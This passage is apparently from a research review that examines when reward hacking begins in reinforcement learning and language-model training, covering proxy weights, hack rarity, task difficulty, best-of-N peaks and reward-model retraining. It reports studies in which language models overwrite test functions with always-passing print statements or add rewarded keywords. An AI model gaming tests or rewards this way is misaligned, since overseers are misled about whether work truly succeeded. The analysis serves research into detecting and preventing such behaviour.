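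But they chose 0.03 by tuning on one environment and then kept it, so the study does not test whether the best coefficient is the same elsewhere. The effect of a bonus with this coefficient also varied. In a game with an invisible path, the bonus raised one type of agent with memory from 16% success to 56% when the main reward came only at the goal. When the main reward also rewarded each step of progress along the path, the bonus lowered that agent's success from 75% to 61%. For an agent without memory, the bonus lowered success from 6% to zero even with the goal-only reward. In a game where the agent's actions could not affect what it saw, the bonus made no real difference.

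Malegaonkar and colleagues also collected coefficients from earlier work. One kind of novelty bonus had a coefficient of 0.1 in MiniGrid and 100 in NetHack, two families of games, and in neither case was the bonus rescaled to a standard size. A thousandfold difference like this may reflect differences in units more than differences in safety.

### Rescaling by the size of the proxy

If the thresholds differ mostly because the proxies use different units, putting every proxy on a common scale should bring the thresholds closer together. Testing this properly requires varying the proxy weight in several environments and reporting both the proxy return and the true return, which few studies do. Karwowski and colleagues varied the weight across thousands of environments, but the environments were tiny and the rewards random. Wahi recommends always reporting the two returns separately, because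 the gap between them changes with the proxy's units.

A sweep by Laidlaw and colleagues comes fairly close. It covers three of the environments that Pan and colleagues used, though in the glucose task the proxy is the cost of insulin and the true reward is the patient's health. Laidlaw and colleagues trained agents on the proxy alone and varied a penalty for departing from a reference policy. Since the reward is all proxy, varying the penalty amounts to varying the proxy weight. They report only true reward in their full results.

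They also report the standard deviation of each proxy under the reference policy, which can be used to rescale the thresholds. The table uses a penalty on how far the states and actions the agent visits diverge from those the reference policy visits (the chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures). It gives the two neighbouring penalty strengths between which median true reward first rose above the reference policy's.

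| Environment | Standard deviation of proxy | Penalty at the switch | Penalty ÷ standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.0002 | 0.00001 to 0.00002 | 0.05 to 0.1 |
| COVID-19 | 0.08 | 0.0008 to 0.0016 | 0.01 to 0.02 |
| Glucose | 0.05 | 0.0025 to 0.005 | 0.05 to 0.1 |

The raw thresholds differ by a factor of 250. After rescaling, they differ by a factor of about 5, and traffic and glucose fall in the same range. The sample is only three environments, but it suggests that much of the apparent variation between environments comes from the size of the proxy, which a designer can measure before training.

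Even after rescaling, the onset is sharper in some environments than in others. In traffic, doubling the penalty from 0.00001 to 0.00002 raised median true reward from about −54,000 to −1,350, though at least one of the five seeds still hacked at the higher value. In the glucose task, raising true reward from −164,000 to −47,500 took a twentyfold increase in the penalty, from 0.0005 to 0.01. True reward improved at every step in between, and a gradual onset like this gives a designer some warning, unlike the sudden onset in traffic.

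Laidlaw and colleagues' theory also includes the correlation between the rewards. If r is that correlation under the reference policy and σ is the proxy's standard deviation, they derive a penalty strength of

σ × √(1 − r²)

This is 0.44σ when r is 0.9 and 0.14σ when r is 0.99. The switches in the table occurred at 0.1σ or below, and the formula gives values that low only when r is above 0.995. The theory therefore looks conservative, which is expected because its guarantee has to hold for every environment with a given correlation.

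### When the location of a jump is predictable

A change can be abrupt and still predictable, as when water boils at a known temperature. Defenders of the exchange-rate view can accept everything Pan and colleagues observed and reply that the jumps look unpredictable because nobody calculated where they would occur.

The threshold for reward hacking is easy to calculate in a very small environment. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) describes a grid world in which a designer mistakenly puts a positive reward on a pit. Ending the episode in the pit becomes the best policy when that reward exceeds 7.774. With a reward of 20, the trained agent went for the pit in all ten seeds, as predicted. With a reward of 5, an undertrained agent also went for the pit, which the researchers at first mistook for reward hacking. The threshold correctly identified when the pit became the best policy, but it can't predict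 what an agent will do before it has learned that policy.

Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, made a similar prediction for language models, and it held up well. They studied models trained without an answer key, where an answer is rewarded if it is the most common in a group. This reward uses agreement as a proxy for correctness, and the model tends to collapse onto one answer, right or wrong. A bonus for rare answers can prevent this. The bonus is c × ln(1/share), where share is the fraction of the group giving that answer.

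The threshold for c comes from a group that has nearly collapsed, with one dissenting answer among G. Each majority answer earns 1 plus a bonus of c × ln[G/(G − 1)]. The dissenting answer earns only its bonus, c × ln G. It comes out ahead when

c × ln(G − 1) > 1

For groups of eight, the predicted threshold is 1/ln 7, or 0.514. Hwang and Hwang tested this on 128 mathematics problems and found the switch between 0.45 and 0.6. When they added the bonus after GRPO's division by the standard deviation instead of before it, the predicted threshold was 1.375 and the switch came between 1.2 and 1.8. In a simpler test with multiple-choice questions and group sizes from 8 to 64, every run collapsed at 0.8 times the predicted threshold and none did at about 1.2 times it.

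The method of calculating the coefficients carried over from one reward to another, but the coefficients themselves did not. Hwang and Hwang calculated two boundaries for the coefficient of a different way of keeping answers varied, which pulls the model towards choosing all answers equally often. Below the lower boundary the model always collapses, above the upper one it never does, and in between the outcome depends on the starting policy. With ten possible answers and groups of 16, the boundaries are 0.09 and 0.24 if the reward is the share of other answers that agree, and 0.36 and 0.77 if only the majority answer earns a reward. A coefficient of 0.3 would therefore always prevent collapse under the first reward and never prevent it under the second.

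This is the best evidence that an abrupt onset can be predictable, but it does not establish a critical proxy weight. Hwang and Hwang varied the strength of an exploration term, with no true reward in the mixture. Collapse onto one answer also differs from a loss of true return. On the mathematics problems, a model with c = 0.6 avoided collapse but answered correctly on 36.5% of attempts, compared with 48.1% for models without the bonus. Its advantage was in variety, with at least one of 32 attempts correct on 71% of problems, compared with 56% for models without the bonus. Hwang and Hwang's calculation also covers every answer the model could give, whereas the larger networks in the traffic simulation found a policy that the smaller ones had not shown.

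Researchers could settle much of this dispute with an experiment in several environments like those of Pan and colleagues. They would rescale each proxy by its standard deviation, calculate a critical weight from the hacks that small agents find, and publish the predictions. They would then train small and large agents just below and just above each predicted weight, with several seeds, and record the proxy and true returns. If agents of both sizes switched to hacking where predicted in most environments, the onset would be abrupt but predictable. If only the small agents did, the calculation would be failing because larger agents find hacks that it left out. Pan and colleagues' warning about extrapolation would then apply to calculated thresholds as well as to trends.

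## How task difficulty and the rarity of the hack change the onset

A more capable agent may find hacks that a weaker one misses, but it also succeeds more often at the true task. That success could delay hacking, because an agent that is still improving at the true task has something to learn besides the hack. The onset would then depend on how much the agent can still learn from the true task, as well as on the nominal weight. Li and colleagues' threshold already includes difficulty through ρ, the success rate of honest attempts. Other researchers have varied the difficulty of the task or the rarity of the hack directly.

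### A hidden keyword

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), written by Jessica Li, describes a set of small experiments with an explicit proxy weight. A language model with 1 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 1B, trained for 100 steps on

(1 − h) × visible task score + h × hidden keyword score

The visible task was to write a short text that passed checks such as having exactly five sentences and no commas. The hidden reward, which the prompt never mentioned, was 1 if the text contained an unrelated word, usually "silver".

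Here h is the proxy weight. The post gives no value for it and, apart from a control with no hidden reward, does not list it among the factors varied, so the experiments cannot show how the onset depends on the weight. They are also very small, costing under a dollar each. Prime Intellect sells training services and used the post to launch a programme of free training credits.

The post counts use of the keyword as hacking, but under the definition used so far, it is hacking only if it lowers the visible score.

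### How rarity changes the onset step

Prime Intellect varied rarity by rewarding a different word in each run. It asked for a story about an ancient forest and used none of the usual checks. The last column below is calculated from the starting frequency and the batch size of 128.

| Rewarded word | Starting frequency | Steps to 50% use | Chance that a starting batch contains it |
|---|---|---|---|
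| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 | 18% |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 33% |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 45% |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 87% |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | nearly 100% |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 | 100% |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% by step 100 and was still rising. Above a starting frequency of about 1%, the post reports a roughly log-linear pattern, with each doubling of the frequency saving 3 to 5 steps. This pattern would be expected if every training step multiplied the odds of using the word by the same factor. A factor of 1.26 gives 18 steps for "midnight" and 11 for "forgotten", matching both results.

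The same factor gives only 23 to 28 steps for the three rarest words, far fewer than they took, probably because the model can't learn from a reward it hasn't yet received. At the start, most batches contain no "Tuesday", so many steps pass before one appears. The post says that the relationship flattens below 1%, but its own figures show it getting steeper, with the doubling from "Tuesday" to "copper" saving more than 55 steps.

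The starting frequencies of the rare words are also uncertain. All six percentages are multiples of 1/640, which suggests they come from 640 sampled stories and that "Tuesday" appeared in only one. The words differed in how well they fitted the stories as well as in rarity. "Copper" fitted easily into forest stories, whereas rewarding "Tuesday" changed what the stories were about, and the share containing "iron" rose by 20 percentage points.

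Prime Intellect concludes that no level of rarity is safe and that rare hacks just take longer to emerge. That is plausible if training continues without limit, but in a finite run a hack can be rare enough that it is unlikely to appear at all. For example, a hack that starts at a rate of one in a million outputs has about a 1% chance of appearing in 100 steps of 128 outputs each.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* gives some evidence of such a floor. In its environment of about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, reinforcement learning produced hacking less readily than expected. EleutherAI suspects that the Qwen 3 models it used tend not to carry a hack over from one problem to another. If so, training would have to find and reinforce each exploit many times.

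By contrast, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes a setting in which all ten runs hacked, although the Qwen3-4B model had shown no hacking before training. In that setting, a single loophole, overwriting the tests, worked on every problem. The number of problems a hack works on may therefore matter as much as its starting frequency. Deng and colleagues also found that starting frequency was not enough to determine the onset.

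### How difficulty changes the onset step

Prime Intellect next kept "silver" as the keyword and changed how the visible checks counted towards the score.

| Scoring rule | Visible score during training | Steps to 50% keyword use |
|---|---|---|
| Must pass every check | near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Any one check is enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
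| Average of all checks | 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The keyword spread fastest when the task was unreachable, somewhat more slowly when it was trivial, and most slowly when it was moderate and the model could improve gradually. The evidence for this order is weak, because the post reports no repeated runs for these settings and the two moderate tasks differ by 19 steps, more than the 7 steps between the trivial task and the nearest moderate one.

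Prime Intellect reports that adding a check that forbade the letter "v" encouraged hacking, even though using "silver" now lowered the model's visible score. This result is harder to reconcile with the exchange-rate formula, which implies that a hack that loses more visible score should need a higher weight. Prime Intellect attributes the result to the difficulty of avoiding "v" in general, which left the model less room to improve on the visible task.

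An instruction meant to prevent hacking also made it happen sooner. Telling the 1B model not to write about metals or metallic colours moved the takeover from step 64 to step 41. Mentioning metals may have made "silver" more likely from the start, but the post doesn't report the starting frequencies needed to check this.

### Two rewards in one group of answers

Prime Intellect explains these results as competition between the two rewards for a limited learning signal. Under GRPO, this could work as follows. Suppose the model writes eight answers, one of which contains the keyword, and the keyword reward has a weight h of 0.1. If the visible task is trivial or unreachable, all eight answers get the same visible score. The weight then cancels when GRPO normalises the rewards, and the keyword answer gets an advantage of +2.65.

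When four answers have a visible score of 1 and four have 0.5, the normalised score of the answer containing the keyword depends on which group it is in. If it is one of the better answers, the rewards are one of 1.0, three of 0.9 and four of 0.45, and its normalised score is +1.30. If it is one of the weaker answers, the rewards are four of 0.9, one of 0.55 and three of 0.45, and its normalised score is −0.64. If both cases are equally likely, the average is +0.33, about an eighth of the value when all the visible scores were the same.

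| h | Keyword answer's score, equal visible scores | Keyword answer's average score, mixed visible scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.65 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 2.65 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 2.65 | 2.11 |

The weight has a large effect when the visible scores vary and none when they don't. A better predictor of the onset than h might therefore be the share of the variation in reward that comes from the proxy. If the two rewards are uncorrelated within the group, this is

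proxy share = h² × V(proxy) ÷ [h² × V(proxy) + (1 − h)² × V(true)]

where V is the variance of each reward within the group. In the example with mixed scores, the share is about 2% at h = 0.1 and 64% at h = 0.5. With equal visible scores, it is 100% at every h above zero.

This form of competition depends on dividing by the standard deviation. Without that step, the keyword answer's average score is 7h/8 in both kinds of group, so variation in the visible scores adds noise but doesn't weaken the average push towards the keyword. It is unclear from the post whether its training does this. Many optimisers rescale updates in other ways, which could have a similar effect.

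The signals can also compete when an output must either hack or solve the problem, as when the hack is to rewrite the tests. Suppose a hack and a correct program earn the same reward and every other program earns nothing. In a group of 16 with one hack and no correct programs, the hack's advantage is √15, or about +3.87. If the group also has seven correct programs, the hack and each correct program have an advantage of +1, so the correct programs together have seven times the hack's advantage.

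Very easy tasks should therefore encourage one kind of hack and discourage the other. A model can add a keyword to a perfect answer, so once it has mastered the task, the keyword is the only thing left to learn. But rewriting the tests earns no extra reward when a legitimate solution would already pass them.

### Hacking that recedes and returns

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, studied this second kind of hack in Phi-4-mini (4 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion). The models wrote programs for medium and hard LeetCode problems, earning a reward of 0.5 if the code compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. They could also overwrite the function that ran the tests, although the prompt never told them to.

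Hacking came in three phases. In roughly the first 10 steps, the models rewrote the tests in many outputs, but the new tests were genuine and the models' programs failed them. From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems. They then went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing them with print statements that always passed. Both models showed this pattern across five random seeds. By the end of training, Phi-4-mini hacked on 99.9% of test problems and Llama on 78.9%.

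This makes the starting hack rate harder to use as a predictor. The models often tried to hack from the first step, but these attempts earned little until they found a version that worked. Counting every attempt would have put the onset far too early, and an observer at step 20 could have concluded that hacking had stopped.

Wu and Tang suspected that hacking returned because correct answers were too rare to provide much reward. They first replaced the medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones. Phi-4-mini then kept solving problems without returning to hacking, but Llama, which solved fewer of them, still returned to it.

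They then capped the number of correct outputs that could contribute to each update at 50, 40, 30, 20 or 10 out of 256. Hacking returned sooner with lower caps in both models. The rewards for a correct program and for a successful hack stayed the same, so this is the most direct evidence that the onset can change even when the nominal weight is fixed. But the cap also limits how much the models learn about honest programming, so the experiment cannot show whether hacking returned sooner because correct outputs competed with it less in each update or because the models improved more slowly at the task.

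Wong and colleagues tested difficulty on a larger scale, with ten seeds per setting and the same two ways of earning reward. They trained Qwen3-4B on three sets of problems, of which it initially solved 20%, 38% and 49%. With no monitor to discourage hacking, all ten runs on the hardest set came to hack more often than they answered correctly, compared with six of ten on the easiest. If difficulty made no difference, the four runs that did not would all fall in the easiest set only about 4% of the time. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on the easiest set than on the hardest.

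Wong and colleagues extended the runs on the easiest set from 400 to 800 steps to check whether easier problems only postponed hacking, and found only minor changes. In Li and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, lowering the proxy weight usually delayed hacking, but it still took over. More correct answers may give lasting protection because they leave fewer groups in which the only successful response is a hack.

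Deng and colleagues found that hacking began earlier when training started with easy problems than under many other orders, possibly because the hard problems were then grouped at the end, where correct answers were scarce. They also found that sampling more outputs per problem could make hacking begin earlier. A larger group is more likely to contain a correct answer, which should delay hacking, but it is also more likely to contain a rare hack, and the second effect seems to have been stronger in their runs.

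### What this predicts for a weight sweep

If competition controls the onset, the effect of the weight w should depend on task difficulty. Lowering w should delay hacking considerably on tasks where the model is steadily improving, and a low enough w may prevent it. It should change little on tasks the model almost never solves, as long as training divides by the standard deviation. If the hack is a harmless addition, such as a keyword, a low w may hold it off only until the visible score stops improving.

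Three results would count against this account. If a given change in w moved the onset by the same number of steps on unreachable and moderate tasks, competition would not be the main cause. As a stricter test, runs with similar proxy shares and equally rare hacks should begin hacking at similar steps, even if their weights and tasks differ. If they didn't, the proxy share would be no better a predictor than w. The third result would be a hack that took over just as fast after researchers made correct answers more common but left the rewards and the hack's starting frequency unchanged.

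Some of Li and colleagues' results show that neither difficulty nor rarity alone is enough to predict whether a hack takes over. Before training, negative answers made up 0.7% of the 1.7B model's outputs and 0.5% of the 4B model's. The hack was about equally rare in both, but at w = 0.1 it took over only in the smaller model. The larger model started with the lower pass@4, so a prediction based on initial difficulty would have picked the wrong model. However, the larger model learned more when rewarded for correctness alone, which fits the idea that room to improve matters more than the starting success rate.

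Even that does not explain why the 4B model collapsed with the brevity bonus at the same weight and on the same problems, since it had as much to learn about mathematics in both runs. The proxy differed, and the brevity bonus may have interfered with learning more directly, by cutting short the working the model needed to reach correct answers.

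## Whether true return has one peak, and whether the peak stays in place

A designer could measure true return as optimisation increases and stop at the peak, instead of predicting the onset from difficulty or rarity. This works well only if there is a single peak, because a search that stops at the first decline could miss a higher peak further on. The designer can reuse the stopping point only if the peak stays in place when the proxy, the prompts or the model changes.

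### The single-peak theorem

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* presents a theorem about methods with one setting that controls how strongly they optimise the proxy, such as N in best-of-N. Under the theorem, if the method meets two conditions and the true reward is bounded, average true reward has at most one turning point as the setting increases. It could therefore rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall (reward hacking), or fall and then rise, which the paper calls "reward grokking".

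The theorem orders outputs by their proxy percentile, u, the share of the starting model's outputs with a lower proxy score. One condition, strict total positivity of order 2, is that for any two outputs, a stronger setting makes the one with the higher proxy score more likely relative to the other. In best-of-N, for example, the percentile of the chosen output has density N × u^(N−1). Going from N = 2 to N = 4 multiplies this density by 2u², which nearly doubles it at the 99th percentile and halves it at the 50th.

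The other condition is that, when the setting increases slightly, the proportional change in an output's probability rises with its proxy percentile, so that low-scoring outputs lose probability and high-scoring ones gain it. For best-of-N, this change is 1/N + ln u, where u is the percentile written as a fraction, and it is zero at u = e^(−1/N). Outputs therefore gain probability only above about the 37th percentile at N = 1, the 90th at N = 10 and the 99th at N = 100.

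Best-of-N meets both conditions, as does best-of-Poisson, a method the paper introduces that sets the number of answers to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution. Multiplying each output's probability by exp(λ × proxy score), as the best policy under a KL penalty does, also meets them. Soft best-of-N, which generates N answers and picks one at random with better odds for higher-scoring answers, has no such guarantee.

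The proof starts from the slope of average true reward, which equals the average of

true reward × proportional change in probability

A bounded true reward can be shifted so that it is never negative. The product is then negative or zero below the break-even percentile and positive or zero above it, so it changes sign at most once. Karlin proved that averaging a function over a totally positive family of distributions cannot add sign changes. The paper concludes that the slope changes sign at most once as the setting increases, so there is at most one turning point.

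But Karlin's theorem applies to a fixed function, and this product changes with the setting because the break-even percentile moves. A counterexample shows that the theorem it is used to prove is too strong as stated. Suppose an output is worth 1 if its proxy percentile is between 50 and 90 or above 99.9, and 0 otherwise. The expected true reward under best-of-N is then 0.40 at N = 1, 0.61 at N = 3, 0.05 at N = 50 and 0.63 at N = 1,000. The true reward is bounded and best-of-N meets both conditions, but the expected true reward peaks at N = 3 and has a trough near N = 45.

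### When there is only one peak

*Whether or Where?* (2026) proves a narrower result for best-of-N that avoids this problem. It adds the condition that the calibration curve, which plots average true reward against proxy percentile, rises to a single maximum and then falls. True reward then has a single peak in N.

The reason is fairly simple. Going from N to N + 1 answers changes average true reward by the sum, over the whole calibration curve, of

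u^N × (1 − u) × change in the curve at u

As N grows, u^N shrinks faster at low percentiles than at high ones. The curve rises only before its maximum and falls only after it, so the falls gain weight relative to the rises. Once an extra answer stops raising true return, no later one can raise it. If the curve is still falling at the highest proxy scores, true return peaks at a finite N.

A toy example in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* has a calibration curve of this kind, proportional to u¹²(1 − u) and scaled to a maximum of 1. Average true reward rises from 0.19 at N = 1 to 0.68 at N = 12 or 13, then falls to 0.32 at N = 80.

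A mixture of prompts can have several peaks even if each prompt has only one. *Whether or Where?* gives the example of easy prompts that peak early and hard prompts that peak late. If the exponent in the toy example is 1 for half the prompts and 1,000 for the other half, the average true reward is 0.34 at N = 2, 0.10 at N = 40 and 0.34 again at N = 1,000. A designer could avoid the trough by choosing N separately for each group of prompts. The curve for a single prompt can be irregular too, as in the riddle from Gao and colleagues, where the gold score fell and then recovered.

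A similar result holds for the proxy weight. With an all-proxy reward and a KL penalty of strength β, the multiplier is again exp[(w/β) × proxy score]. If average true reward rises and then falls as the proxy score increases, true return on that prompt has at most one peak as w increases. With true reward in the mixture, the best policy at weight w is the best policy at w = 0, reweighted by

exp[(w/β) × (proxy score − true score)]

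The answer then depends on how true reward varies with the gap between the two scores among the w = 0 policy's outputs. Neither result applies to the course of a single training run, during which Wu and Tang found that hacking can recede and return.

### Finding the peak with HedgeTune

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* also provides a procedure, HedgeTune, for finding the peak without trying every setting. The designer samples outputs from the starting model, scores each one on both the proxy and the true reward, and converts the proxy scores to percentiles. For best-of-N, the peak is where

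∫ true reward(u) × (1 + N ln u) × u^(N−1) du = 0

The integral runs from 0 to 1 and is proportional to the slope of average true reward. HedgeTune estimates it from the scored sample, finds the N that makes it zero, and rounds to a whole number. Best-of-Poisson and soft best-of-N have similar equations.

HedgeTune needs true scores only once, so it suits designers who have a reliable judge that is too expensive to use on every answer. But many of those scores must be for outputs that the proxy rates near the top of its range. At N = 1,000, the chosen answer comes from the top 0.1% of outputs about 63% of the time. One of the paper's experiments scored 12,600 outputs per prompt, and only about 13 of those are in that range. The slope is also zero at a trough, so in the earlier counterexample HedgeTune could return N = 45, which is nearly the worst choice available. Calculating the slope at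 many values of N is safer.

The paper tested HedgeTune on 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post, written by a model with 1.4 billion parameters. The proxy agreed with the true reward except among the top 5% to 20% of outputs, where it ranked better summaries lower. True reward rose and then fell as N increased, and HedgeTune found the peak. Even when the proxy misranked only the top 5%, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen temperature scored about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-N from N = 50 onwards. The experiment is a good test of the search procedure but only weak evidence for the theorem, because the researchers built a single reversal into the proxy.

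A more realistic experiment used a gold reward model and proxies with 44 million parameters, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. Some training sets had 25% of their labels flipped. Where hacking appeared, tuning N, or the temperature in soft best-of-N, kept true reward at its peak. If a proxy conflicts with the true reward throughout its range, the best setting is no optimisation.

### Heavy-tailed proxy errors

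Best-of-N uses only the ranking of outputs, so it treats a huge proxy score like any other top score. Training with a KL penalty also depends on the size of the scores, which is why the penalty can fail when the proxy has the heavy-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues studied. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows, whereas in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, it falls at least exponentially.

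Their proof constructs a policy that gains proxy reward cheaply. The policy makes outputs scoring above t more common, until they are a fraction 1/t of all outputs. These outputs add at least t × 1/t = 1 to the average proxy score, however large t is. The KL cost is roughly

(1/t) × ln [(1/t) ÷ starting probability of a score above t]

The table compares a heavy-tailed proxy, for which the starting probability of a score above t is 1/t³, with a proxy whose scores follow a standard normal distribution.

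| Score threshold t | Share of outputs above it | KL, heavy tail (nats) | KL, normal (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 500 |

With heavy-tailed proxy scores, the policy gains between 1.3 and 1.5 proxy points in each row, and its KL divergence from the original policy approaches zero as the scores become more extreme. With normal scores, favouring extreme outputs requires a very large divergence, and no policy can raise the average score by 1 with a divergence below 0.5 nats. In the last row of the heavy-tailed case, 99.9% of outputs are as likely to be good as before, so true return can hardly improve unless the true reward is also heavy-tailed.

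For such a proxy, the objective w × proxy return − β × KL has no maximum at any positive w, because proxy return can grow without limit while KL stays near zero. No weight above zero is then safe. Real outputs have limited length, so their scores have a finite maximum, but if that maximum is large enough, the largest safe weight could still be tiny. Capping the proxy prevents the problem, though Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap can do harm where extreme rewards are real, as in stock trading.

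*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing KL with Rényi divergence, which more heavily penalises large increases in the probability of rare outputs. Any fixed limit on this divergence also limits the proxy gain, provided that the reward's tails shrink at least as fast as a stretched exponential. The 1/t³ tail in the table shrinks too slowly to meet this condition.

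Heavy tails in the proxy's errors also affect whether true reward peaks. Kwa and colleagues consider a simpler kind of optimisation that keeps only outputs whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. If the errors are independent of true reward and sufficiently heavy-tailed, average true reward rises above its starting level and then returns to it as the threshold increases, so it must peak somewhere. If the errors are independent but their tails are light enough, and true reward has no upper limit, average true reward keeps rising and never peaks.

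The outcome can be worse if the errors depend on the true reward. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives an example in which outputs with lower true reward tend to have larger, heavy-tailed errors. Maximising the proxy then drives the true reward to its minimum.

The evidence so far suggests that errors that depend on the true reward are a more immediate problem than heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences that a reward model with 7 billion parameters would score unusually highly. Producing the best of these sequences 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average proxy score by only about 0.02. They therefore attribute the decline in Gao and colleagues' curves to errors that depend on the true reward, although they could not rule out heavy tails in the reward models that Gao and colleagues used.

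### Combining two proxies

A proxy's peak can also move when training adds a second proxy. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One proxy, METEOR, scored how closely the wording matched a person's actual reply. The other checked whether the reply had the same intent as the person's, such as asking a question. The average of six other measures of text quality and variety served as the true reward. The researchers chose these measures so that both proxies would show over-optimisation, so the study cannot show how common over-optimisation is.

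They first trained on each proxy alone, with five seeds and no KL penalty, and plotted the evaluation score against the proxy score. In both cases, the evaluation score rose and then fell as the proxy score increased. They call the proxy score at this peak the proxy point. They then used the same runs to fit the evaluation score as a function of both proxies. The highest point of the fitted surface differed from the two separate proxy points.

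Moskovitz and colleagues attribute the difference to correlation between the proxies. That is plausible, but they studied only one pair of proxies and did not vary the correlation. An invented formula shows how an interaction could move the peak. Let x and y be the gains on two proxies, and let the true gain be

2x + 2y − x² − y² − xy

True return peaks at a gain of 1 when either proxy is raised alone, but at gains of 2/3 each when both are raised together, because both add to the same harm. If the last term were +xy, the joint peak would be at gains of 2 each. Stopping each proxy at a gain of 1 would therefore go too far in the first case and not far enough in the second.

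Their remedy replaces fixed proxy weights with weights that change during training. The agent stays as close as it can to its starting policy while holding each proxy's score at its proxy point. Training raises a proxy's weight when its score is below that point and lowers the weight when the score is above it. In the version that aims to hit each proxy point exactly, a weight can become negative, which pushes the score back down.

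This version and one that treated the targets as minimums both scored higher in evaluation than PPO with the best fixed weights from ten trial runs. A version that maximised both proxies while treating the targets as upper limits did less well, which the researchers attribute to unstable training. When they trained for three times as long, the exact-target method was also more stable than PPO with fixed weights. This suggests that a fixed weight may work well only for the training length at which the designer tuned it.

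The method still depends on accurate targets. Lowering them by 10% produced faster early progress but a lower plateau, and raising them by 10% led to over-optimisation. Targets taken from the joint surface worked better than those taken from each proxy separately. Finding accurate targets requires measuring the true reward.

Moskovitz and colleagues also searched for the targets during a single run by adjusting them in response to the evaluation score. The search did well overall, but in one run it settled on a local maximum of the fitted surface instead of the highest point. This may be a sign of several real peaks, or it may come from the fitting method, since a polynomial of degree 10 can easily produce extra bumps.

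*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later used the constrained method as a baseline with a single learned reward model. The paper found a new proxy point for that model by training without a KL penalty and comparing the results with a gold model.

### Retraining the proxy

Developers often collect new preferences on the current policy's outputs and retrain the reward model, which could move the peak outwards or remove it. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy against proxy reward models with 70 million and 160 million parameters, and used a 7-billion-parameter gold model to label the preferences and measure true reward. In each round, they collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions and ran PPO for 6,000 steps with a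 weak, fixed KL penalty. The proxy supplied all of the reward in every round.

After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. By the fourth round it stayed positive even at high KL, if each round restarted from the original policy. The improvements shrank after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained under every method. Retraining therefore makes the decline milder, but Wolf and colleagues do not report how far the peak moved, so they do not test Gao and colleagues' prediction that k rounds would move it k times as far out.

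Training on the data from all rounds worked best, particularly between 50 and 200 nats, but by the last round that method also had four times as much data. Using only the latest round's data kept the amount constant and still did much better than the first round, so some of the benefit probably comes from having labels on outputs like those the policy now produces.

The starting policy also mattered. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round and could not recover, even with a new reward model. Its average gold score did not exceed zero in the third or fourth round. A better proxy may therefore delay the peak for a fresh policy, but a policy that has already passed the old peak may still not recover.

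*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model on the original comparisons but gives more weight to those that resemble the current policy's outputs. The final reward was higher than with standard PPO, which stagnated early. The useful amount of optimisation can therefore change without new preference labels.

### When a peak can be reused

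A small change in the proxy can move the peak a long way. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers one question whose correct and wrong answers have normally distributed proxy scores. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy rises with N and then falls. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

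N = exp[(difference in means)² ÷ (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

This estimate gives only a rough value for the N at which accuracy peaks. If the difference in means is 1, that N is about 7 when the standard deviations differ by 0.5 and about 3,000 when they differ by 0.25. Retraining a proxy could plausibly change the spread of wrong answers' scores by 0.25 without making the proxy noticeably less accurate on ordinary comparisons.

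With best-of-N, a designer can reasonably reuse a peak if the calibration curve has not changed, which usually requires the same proxy, starting model and mix of prompts. With a KL penalty and an all-proxy reward, the peak also carries over to a new β if the designer keeps w/β constant. Changing only the policy's size may also be safe, but the evidence is a single comparison, in which Gao and colleagues' two policies peaked at almost the same KL.

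A designer who retrains the proxy, adds another one or changes the prompts needs to measure true reward again. They could start by scoring outputs at the old peak and at settings well below and above it. If the old setting no longer has the highest true reward, the peak has moved. If it still does, there could be another peak beyond the range tested, so the result supports keeping the old setting but not optimising further.

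## Whether the onset step can be forecast before or during training

Measuring true return after every change to a run takes a lot of resources, so even an approximate forecast of the onset step would be useful. A designer can use a forecast made before training to choose between training methods. Forecasts made during a run can use more information, but they have to come early enough for the designer to act on them.

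### Forecasts from the starting model

The simplest forecasts need only a sample of outputs from the untrained model. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small language models on a puzzle game in which the right action was sometimes rare. Each run learned the rare action everywhere or not at all. The outcome depended on the expected number of groups of attempts in which the rare action would win, and a run had even odds of learning it at about 35 such groups. This count predicted the outcome for groups of 4 to 256 attempts and models of 1.3 million to 85 million parameters, although the threshold moved with model size and training settings.

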